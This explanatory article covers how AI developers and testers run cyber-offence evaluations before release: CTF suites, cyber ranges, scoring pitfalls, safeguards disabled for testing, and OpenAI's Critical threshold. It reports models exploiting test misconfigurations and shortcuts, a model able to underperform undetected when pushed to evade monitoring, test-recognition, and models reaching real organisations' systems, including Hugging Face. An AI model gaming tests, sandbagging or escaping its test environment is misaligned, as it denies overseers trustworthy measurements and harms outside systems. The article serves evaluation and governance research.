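# Cyber-offence evaluations before AI model releases, and how to read their results when the test can fail

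## What is a cyber-offence evaluation, and why is it run before release?

A cyber-offence evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems by finding weaknesses in software, turning them into working attacks, and combining several attacks to reach a goal. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests on a new model before releasing it, sometimes with help from specialist companies or government institutes. They use the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Safeguards restrict what users can do with a released model through refusals learned in training, classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations and block some of them), monitoring, and limits on access.

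The result can lead a developer to strengthen a model's protections, as OpenAI did for a model it released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's document describing the model's testing, Astra can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks. It needs suitable tools and access to do this, but no step-by-step human direction. Before the launch, OpenAI had also announced that advanced cybersecurity work would at first be open only to a group of testers.

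Defenders need the same skills to find and repair flaws in their own systems, so a high score does not by itself show that a model is harmful. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) defines "cyber-capable" by the tasks a model can perform, and separates this from claims about the model's intent, its deployment or the damage it might do.

### One run, from instructions to score

A common form of the test is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, which comes from human hacking competitions. The model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof that it got in.

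In an invented example, a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a badly built booking site for an imaginary ferry company. She sets up two virtual machines on a closed network. One hosts the site, where she has planted a flaw and a file that the model can reach by exploiting the flaw. The file contains a long random string, called the flag. The other machine is the model's workstation, with ordinary security tools installed. Her instructions give the model its goal (retrieve the flag from the ferry company's server), the server's address, and directions for using the tools. The machines, the network, the tools and the instructions together make up the test environment.

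A language model produces only text, so it also needs a harness, which is software that lets it act as an agent. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on the workstation and adds the output to the model's memory, and the model then writes the next command. In the ferry example, the model looks over the site, pursues an idea that fails, and tries another. In the nineteenth round it finds the planted flaw, opens the file and submits the string. The scorer, which is the program, model or person that decides whether a run counts as a pass, compares this answer with the correct one. They match, so the run scores 1. It would have scored 0 if the model had used up its rounds first.

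Real tests follow this pattern closely. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 challenges from professional-level competitions and defines the loop as three repeated steps: act, execute, update. It also splits each challenge into smaller questions, so a model that never reaches the flag can still earn partial credit. Irregular, a company that builds cyber tests for several AI developers, gives the model a goal, details of the environment, instructions for the tools and a limited number of interactions. It counts a run as successful if the flag appears anywhere in the model's commands, their output or the model's own text.

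The number of attempts allowed can greatly affect a model's score. In its tests of the o1 models, OpenAI (2024) allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt and 12 attempts at each challenge, and reported the share of challenges that the model solved within those 12. If a model succeeds on one attempt in twenty, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 12 is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The same model would score 5% on a single try. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a percentage is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

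Larger tests have the same parts but replace the single target with a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines on which the model can attempt a multi-step attack.

### Why developers switch the safeguards off

Testers usually run these evaluations without the protections that ordinary users will encounter. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the goal is to measure "what the underlying model can do".

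A developer needs to know what a model can do before it can choose suitable safeguards. If the test ran with safety classifiers on and the model scored badly, the developer could not tell whether the model was weak or the classifiers had blocked a strong one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an example involving Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional cyber safeguards, and on most interfaces it hands any request they flag to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Those safeguards fired consistently across all the cyber tests, so Fable performed nearly identically to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore reported no separate cyber scores for Fable and published scores for Mythos, tested with safeguards off.

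Safeguards can also fail. After its own testing, Anthropic judged that bypassing Fable's protections was extremely difficult but not impossible, and anyone who succeeded would be using the underlying model. The company also planned to give vetted organisations access to that model's cyber abilities by relaxing the cyber safeguards on Mythos. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presented one underlying model in two forms.

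Developers can turn safeguards off to different degrees. They can remove the outer layer of classifiers and monitoring but keep the refusals that the model learned in training, as in the evaluations that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026. They can go further and test a "helpful-only" version, without that safety training. The difference matters because a model that declines part of an exercise may get a low score for refusing tasks it could have done. The effect is not always large. When OpenAI compared versions of o1-preview with and without the additional safety training for launch, their scores on CTF challenges were about the same.

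Removing refusals is one part of elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Other parts include better tools, more carefully written prompts and more computing power. The strongest published case concerns gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI planned to release for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, so refusals offer little assurance. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at CTF challenges and then measured its performance. Even this version underperformed OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its High level for cybersecurity. A worst-case estimate like this is a much better basis for releasing weights than a test of the model with its refusals intact.

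The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which the developer's own policy requires certain safeguards or limits on release. OpenAI's policy is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Anthropic uses two risk tiers to decide which protections it must develop before broad release. The developer often hopes for a rule-out, the conclusion that a model is below a threshold because it failed tests that any model above it should pass. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical threshold for Astra in August 2026. By the launch in September, OpenAI had decided that the model did meet it. In between, the company tightened security and monitoring for the model's internal use. Testing a model this capable just before public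 release would be too late to guide such measures.

Testing a model without safeguards is safe only while the test environment contains it. In 2026, both companies disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations' systems.

### Ability, tendency and help to an attacker

People ask three different things of these evaluations, and a good answer to one may be a poor answer to the others.

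Capability is what testers can get the model to do when they try hard. The ferry-company run measures capability, as do nearly all the cyber scores that developers publish.

Propensity is what the model tends to do, such as whether it stays within its user's limits. A CTF run is weak evidence of propensity because testers instruct the model to attack, so a model that obeys shows skill and obedience but very little about what it would do unasked. Propensity tests therefore give the model something closer to ordinary work and check whether it exceeds its authority. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra is the company's most capable model at cyber-attack. OpenAI cautions that models sometimes recognise a test, which limits how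 far good behaviour in one predicts behaviour in real use.

The field often uses "uplift" to mean the difference a model makes to what an attacker can do. Uplift depends on factors outside the model: the attacker's existing skill, the other tools available, the target's defences, and the safeguards in place. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gave no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8, even though it has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, which had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released. Both findings can be true because the uplift comparison was between Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on and an older model. The conclusion about uplift holds only as long as those safeguards work.

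Outside testers make the same distinction. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, stresses that its results come from controlled capability evaluations and do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can obtain, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Its test networks also lack some of the defences of real networks. Siddik writes that public benchmarks in general give "cyber-capable" a practical meaning but do not estimate the real-world risk of autonomous attacks.

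### When a score is wrong

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. The ferry-company scorer checks only whether the right string arrived. Companies like Irregular prefer such checks to expert judgement because they are quick and objective. But the tester wanted to know whether the model could break into the site, and the string is only indirect evidence of that, so it can lead the tester to overestimate or underestimate the model's ability.

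A test overstates a model's ability when the model passes without the skill being tested. The solution may have been in its training data, which is why Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions and Irregular writes most of its challenges in-house. The model may also cheat, which here means passing, or trying to pass, by means the task was not meant to allow, regardless of intent. It can be hard to tell cheating from a legitimate solution. OpenAI noted in 2024 that most of the solutions its o1 models found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. Finding an easier way in is a real hacking skill and useful to an attacker, but it is not evidence that the model has mastered the advanced technique the challenge was written to test.

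Results can understate a model's ability for other reasons too. The simplest is a broken task, which nobody can solve as intended because its design or set-up is faulty. Zhang and colleagues found that many published challenges do not build or cannot be solved, so they included a working solution with each of their own and checked it automatically. A model can also pass a broken task. In one of OpenAI's runs, the target never started, but the model obtained the flag through a misconfiguration of the test infrastructure. Taking that pass at face value would credit the model with a skill that the run did not test.

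Weak elicitation also lowers scores. METR, a research non-profit that examined the o1 models for general autonomy in 2024, got substantial gains from a small amount of work on the harness and judged that only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits of o1-preview. It declined to give a confident upper bound on what the models could do. Changing the harness does not help every model. When Zhang and colleagues did so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved in two of the variants while GPT-4o got worse. A model might also hold back deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, although this does not show that it tends to do so without such instruction.

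Tests that have become too easy also hide differences between models. The research group Epoch AI observed that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview were close to their maximum score, so a large gap in the models' ability to develop exploits was hard to see until harder tests appeared.

Underrating a model can do more harm than overrating it. A developer that overrates a model will probably impose safeguards that obstruct legitimate security work, while one that underrates it may release a capable model with too few safeguards against its use in attacks. Underrating is also harder to rule out. A single pass without cheating proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Ruling out a capability therefore requires much more thorough testing than demonstrating one.

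### From puzzles to real software

Cyber-offence evaluations before release are a recent practice. In September 2024 OpenAI tested o1-preview and o1-mini on more than a hundred CTF challenges. A near-final o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges, 0% of the collegiate ones and 2.5% of the professional ones, and OpenAI rated the cyber risk of both models as low. Without hints, the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested that year solved only challenges that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes. The hardest challenge in the set had taken people almost 25 hours. Anthropic dates its first cyber evaluations to February 2025, when it ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the 40 Cybench challenges. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's success rate on CTF challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. By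 July 2026 Anthropic was reporting five capability tests for Claude Opus 5, along with cyber-range trials by the UK AI Security Institute. In September it dropped the CyberGym benchmark because models were scoring too close to the maximum. The remaining tests in that month's system card used real software such as web browsers and open-source programs, and most of them required the model to turn known flaws into working attacks.

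## What do the different tests measure, and what do they leave out?

Cyber-offence tests range from small puzzles with a planted flaw to attacks on widely used browsers and phones. Passing a more realistic test is stronger evidence that a model could attack a real target, but realistic tests cost more to run and are harder to score and repeat. Developers therefore publish results from a mix of tests, and the same model can do extremely well on one and only moderately well on another.

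### Capture-the-flag suites

Cybench, a set of 40 challenges that Zhang and colleagues took from four competitions, became a common benchmark. Testers usually report the share of challenges that a model solves in a single attempt. Scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most of the rise in the second half of 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. By April 2026, the benchmark could no longer measure improvement. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on 35 of the 40 challenges, and the model scored 100% on single attempts, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's system card.

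NYU CTF Bench is larger, with about 200 challenges from past rounds of the CSAW competition (Siddik). OpenAI drew its own CTF test from this collection, according to Epoch AI. Scores on OpenAI's test rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. In June 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 96.3% on the professional-level challenges. OpenAI retired the test in September because scores were too close to the maximum to separate strong models.

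The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite, with four tiers that range from tasks for technical non-experts to tasks for experts. AISI averages a model's success over repeated runs. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch reports that in a later AISI comparison, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on expert tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. This evidence is too weak to rank the models, because the 2.8-point gap between them is smaller than the 4.4-point gap between Mythos Preview's two published scores.

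Irregular's private suite, Atomic Challenges, has 22 medium and hard tasks in three areas: attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading detection by security tools. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 at least once, as GPT-5.5 had before it. The stronger GPT-6 Astra solved only 20, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that its average success rate was 100% in two of the areas, where Sol averaged 94% and 85%. A single lucky attempt is enough for a task to count as solved, so the average success rate is a better measure of reliability.

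Evasion scores did not measurably improve across three successive models, while their other scores approached the maximum. GPT-5.5 averaged 54% on evasion, Sol 56% in one report and 51% in the next, and Astra 52%. Most CTF challenges do not test stealth, so a high CTF score is not evidence that a model can stay hidden.

A CTF also gives the model information that a real attacker lacks, namely that the target contains a flaw and that some route leads to the flag. The target is usually a single system that nobody is defending. AISI points out that even expert-level challenges test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can require dozens of linked steps across many machines. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that testers add active defenders.

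### Benchmarks built from known vulnerabilities

Unlike CTF challenges, whose flaws are invented, some benchmarks use flaws that people have already found in real programs. This makes the software realistic, but the model often starts with part of the work done.

Epoch AI distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which is finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, which is turning a known weakness into something an attacker can use. These benchmarks can easily mix the two skills. An attack needs both, and models do not improve at them evenly. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

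CVE-Bench consists of 40 web applications with publicly known flaws. A model passes if it achieves any of eight results, such as reading restricted files. OpenAI used 34 of the applications and withheld the source code and the description of the flaw, so its version also required some discovery. OpenAI retired CVE-Bench at the same time as its CTF test.

CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 past vulnerabilities. The model receives a description of a flaw and must write code that crashes the program. The scorer then runs the same code on the repaired version, and the model passes only if that version doesn't crash. Crashing a program falls far short of taking control of it, so a pass shows the model understood the flaw and could reach it, but not that it could build a usable attack. By June 2026, Epoch AI suspected the benchmark was essentially saturated.

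Newer benchmarks are more demanding. The table gives the results OpenAI published in September 2026 for two of its models. The percentages come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. V8 is the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser.

| Benchmark | Task | Size | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in V8 | 41 flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI's internal version | Exploit V8 flaws disclosed in June to August 2026 | – | 11.5% | 39.0% |
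| ExploitGym, version 1 | Exploit known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | 869 flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in two JavaScript engines | 183 flaws | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in one attempt | 262 compiled files from 19 programs | 55.9% | 88.0% |

ExploitBench gives partial credit. Its scorer checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code in the engine, and a model that achieves the last one receives credit for all 16. OpenAI pools the capabilities a model shows over five attempts at each flaw, while Epoch AI averages the attempts. If a model shows three capabilities in one attempt and four in another, with two in common, pooling counts five distinct capabilities and gives 5/16, or 31%. Averaging gives 3.5/16, or 22%. Readers need to check which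 rule each publisher used before comparing their ExploitBench scores.

ExploitGym gives no partial credit. The model must run its own code on a remote target and retrieve a freshly generated flag, and a second model judges whether the attack used the intended flaw. In the benchmark's first published results, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). OpenAI later used a revised version with 869 tasks and no internet access, so the difference between those scores and Astra's 42.4% reflects a changed test as well as a better model. noze also lists 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, level with Sol. That figure presumably describes the model without its safeguards, since Anthropic published no separate cyber scores for Fable.

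The targets in ExploitGym are easier to attack than real ones, because the tests that Epoch AI describes ran with standard security protections switched off. ExploitBench leaves them on, but it covers only the JavaScript engine, and an attacker would also have to get through the layers of defence that a complete browser has around the engine. Some flaws in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit, in which case no model can score 100%.

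Discovery is harder to benchmark, because the test's designers need to know which flaws are there to find. In June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, and turned to evidence from real use. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May.

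This is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the model itself was much better at finding flaws. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The code library curl is a useful comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

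### Cyber ranges

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also counts the steps completed in each attempt, so even failed attempts show how far the model got. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

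Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI noted that this gave little information about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network. When a test's steps must be completed in order, failing an early step leaves the later ones untested.

A result is hard to use without knowing exactly which version of a model the testers ran. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that had kept the same name. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Epoch AI traces part of a public argument about Mythos Preview to confusion between versions. Some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version and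 found the two about equal, while others were discussing a stronger one.

These two ranges had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

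AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Its designers worked through the likely threats and reviewed the design for security, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had succeeded in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt.

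GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). These successes are much stronger evidence than a pass on "The Last Ones", because the model had to find a route that the testers had not put there. But a set-up error gave the model a head start, so the runs do not quite establish that it could do the whole job from the intended starting point. No security team was watching either, so the result does not show whether the model could have gone unnoticed for five hours. The range does not yet offer a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4, though AISI expects to test other developers' models later.

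Outside government, Irregular runs CyScenarioBench, in which a model must carry out a multi-stage attack from start to finish and recover from its own mistakes. Until recently, this was a very hard test. Epoch AI's figures, averaged over single attempts, range from 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 16.6%. In September 2026, Irregular reported 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

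Most ranges are private, which makes their results hard for outsiders to reproduce. Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University published an open alternative in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (2026). One part contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, and the other contains eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines. They tested six AI systems with the same prompts and step limit. The best, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks.

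Some of these networks are lightly defended, with host defences and honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to catch intruders. The systems sometimes altered their attacks to get past the defences, but they also entered honeypots and left signs that a defender could have noticed. They were inconsistent from one run to the next. GPT-5.5 is several models behind the frontier, so its scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The observations about stealth are harder to dismiss as outdated, because Irregular's evasion scores have barely changed since.

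### Real software with no planted flaw

Irregular built FrontierCyber to test models on current phones, databases, browsers and network services. The testers don't plant flaws or tell the model where to look. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* says that each challenge specifies the system under attack, the goal, and the model's starting position, tools and budget. A goal might be to read a protected file or to reach a closed part of a network. The test reveals a hidden value only when the model achieves the goal, so the scorer can confirm success without knowing in advance how the model would do it.

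In this design, testers have to guess how hard a challenge is, because nobody knows whether a usable flaw exists. If they had planted the flaw themselves, they would know roughly how hard it was to find. Irregular estimates the difficulty from properties such as the complexity of the software and how closely people have already examined it, then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. Afterwards it compares these predictions with the models' actual results.

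The first results suggest that the difficulty predictions need improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, which should not happen if the bands reflect real difficulty. The results so far do fit the prediction for the top band, since neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. Irregular warns that a predicted score for a single challenge can be wrong and sensibly recommends reading results across the whole suite. Of the 226 challenges, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34 under the same conditions.

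Real software also changes from week to week, as developers fix flaws and previously unknown ones become public. Irregular therefore freezes a "snapshot" of the suite and compares models only within one snapshot and at the same time. In its reports, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (just under 10%) in the earlier assessment, but 15% in the comparison with Astra, which solved 38%. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's older one would make the gain look fourfold instead of about two and a half times.

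A success on FrontierCyber means that the model broke into something people use, and both OpenAI models found previously unknown flaws during the tests. But the targets may be easier to attack than they would be in ordinary use. For one browser challenge, Irregular had switched off the sandbox that confines code from web pages, so Astra's attack would not by itself have taken over a normally configured browser. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The first challenges also did not test whether the model could avoid detection, although Irregular says it can add logs and alerts that the model must avoid triggering.

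### Tests led by experts

In the most demanding tests, experts choose a valuable target rather than a fixed list of tasks, give the model a lot of time and computing power, and study what it produces. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI chose a widely used browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system. The model received the source code, standard research tools, web access and permission to run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

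Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version under test lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. With only an automatic scorer, the test would have been recorded as a pass after 29 hours, and nobody would have known that the target was weaker than intended. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's privileges to higher ones within 12 hours.

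Irregular tested the same model in the same period but saw no success against fully hardened targets. Both results can be right, because the targets and the effort differed. OpenAI's experts concentrated an unusually large amount of computing on two targets, while Irregular spread its work over hundreds of challenges. Astra can probably break hardened software sometimes when someone puts enough computing into the attempt, and a broad benchmark with a normal amount of computing will probably miss this.

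Expert-led tests are a poor measure of how often a model succeeds. Two successes on two targets are too few to estimate a rate, and OpenAI published no matching trial of an older model. The test also banned human guidance, but OpenAI notes that most vulnerability research with AI agents involves a person who suggests where to look and stops the agent from pursuing dead ends. A skilled attacker working with Astra might well do better than Astra did alone.

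### What else moves a score

Published solutions are the most obvious reason to distrust a high score. During one ExploitBench task, Astra received a known flaw and its repair but failed to build a working attack. It then recalled a different published flaw from memory, used that one, and earned full marks. OpenAI accepts that past exposure may have inflated Astra's 100%. It built the internal version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra scored 39% on it. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder and OpenAI describes those results in terms of how often the model achieved full code execution. The drop is still large enough that the public benchmark's 100% should carry little weight.

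New software does not remove the problem entirely. In one FrontierCyber run, GPT-5.6 Sol got its first lead from a repair that the target's developers had published 55 minutes before the run began. It finished the challenge five hours after the repair appeared, and four days before users could install a version that included it. This skill is worrying because attackers regularly try to exploit flaws before users can install the repairs, but it is different from finding a flaw that nobody knows about. A pass alone does not show which of the two skills the model used.

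Hints have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues first gave each system only a web address or an entry point to the network. When they added details such as the location and type of the flaws, GPT-5.5's score rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on network tasks. Much of the difficulty was evidently in knowing where to look. A benchmark that describes the flaw at the outset doesn't test this ability.

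Results also depend on the computing budget, which testers usually express in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On "The Last Ones", models kept making progress as AISI raised the budget to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve further beyond that. The effect is clearer on "Cooling Tower", where Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 0.1 of the seven steps with 10 million tokens and 1.4 with 100 million, according to Doroshenko. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would have reported almost no ability, so a score from a capped run is best read as a minimum.

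A fixed token budget also favours efficient models. Irregular estimated that a success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. Under a tight cap, part of Astra's lead could come from doing more with the same number of tokens. That efficiency is also a real advantage for an attacker who pays for computing.

The choice of tools and harness matters for the same reason. In its assessment of Sol, Irregular reported FrontierCyber results from whichever harness performed best. This suits a test of capability, since a determined attacker would also look for the best tools, but the score is higher than a typical user would get. Extra attempts also raise scores. On SRE-Bench, Astra scored 88.0% with one attempt and 99.2% with up to four. The order of runs can matter too, as RAND found when one model saved time and money by building on progress another model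 had left in the target system. If testers don't reset the target between runs, they may credit one model with another's work.

### How quickly the tests wear out

OpenAI added SRE-Bench to its testing in September 2026, and Astra scored close to the maximum from the start. Such rapid saturation is now normal. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months". AISI moved from "The Last Ones" to Zero Energy in under eight months, and both Astra models beat the new range almost as soon as AISI published results for it. AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

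AISI has also tried to measure the pace directly by estimating how long a cyber task a model can complete on its own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and also found Mythos Preview ahead of the trend since early 2025, by about seven months (with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months).

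A saturated test can still be used to confirm that a new model has reached a known level, compare smaller models, or detect that an update has made a model worse. It cannot show how far a strong model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. A test can also saturate well below 100%, because mistakes in the tasks may make the last few points impossible to earn or a matter of luck.

The obvious response is to build harder tests, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that larger tests use so much computing that accurately measuring models' security skills is becoming prohibitively expensive. Some testers also told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release.

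## Which results count as crossing a threshold?

Testers report percentages, but developers define their thresholds in words, usually by what an attacker could do with the model or how much harm could follow. OpenAI and Google each choose some performance levels in advance, but their frameworks don't give the numbers, and people at both companies make the final decision after weighing all the evidence. A reader who knows that a model scored 80% on a test therefore can't look up whether it crossed a threshold.

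### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI applied the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that now keep attackers from working on a larger scale. OpenAI says a model could do this by automating a whole operation against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-protected) targets, or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

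There are also two ways to reach the Critical level, and either is enough. In the first, a model with suitable tools works without human help to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. Such attacks are called zero-day exploits because the software's makers have had no time to fix the flaws. In the second, the model receives only a broad goal, then devises a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carries it out from start to finish.

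OpenAI describes High as a significant increase in existing dangers, and Critical as a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

When a model reaches High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and security controls that protect the model from theft. It also requires safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully before the company uses it on a large scale internally. If a model reaches Critical while still in development, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

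The framework describes in some detail what High safeguards might look like but never describes the Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress, and two weeks later OpenAI placed Astra at Critical using the 2025 definitions.

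The consequence was a partial halt. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The training pauses were due partly to Astra and partly to a recent incident in which another OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered.

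These measures were burdensome, but narrower than a halt to all development. They satisfied the framework only if the August security requirements count as its Critical standard. The framework leaves that standard blank, so the question can't be settled from its text.

Critics had also objected to the definitions themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, called the High threshold vague and questioned its emphasis on automation, because a model might make human attackers far more effective before it could automate their work. OpenAI's wording could cover such a model, since it presents automation as an example of how a model could remove bottlenecks. But both of its examples are about automation, so the concern is reasonable. The commentary also considered the Critical threshold extremely high, but less than 17 months after publishing that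 threshold, OpenAI decided that a model had met it.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers. For these tests it has chosen "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest the model may have reached a capability level. The company can then order "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts, consultations or expensive tests by outside organisations.

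The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If a model stays under the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it is below the High threshold and recommend nothing further. Otherwise, the group can ask for a deep dive, or decide that the model has crossed the High threshold and recommend safeguards. The group also considers how sound the test methods were, so it can discount a score it does not trust.

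The group only advises; the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board, so the framework provides internal checks but no independent decision-maker.

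OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a parallel document that the company wrote to meet legal duties, explains that some evaluations can help rule out a capability level, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it. A pass is not enough because these tests are proxies, which are easier than the attacks the threshold describes.

OpenAI sometimes treats a model as over the threshold because it cannot show that the model is under it. It did this with Astra in early August, when "cannot rule out" was enough to bring in the stricter controls. This cautious rule matters more when every strong model passes a test, because the test can then no longer show that any of them is under the threshold. The developer then has to find a harder test or accept the higher classification.

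### Google's early warning

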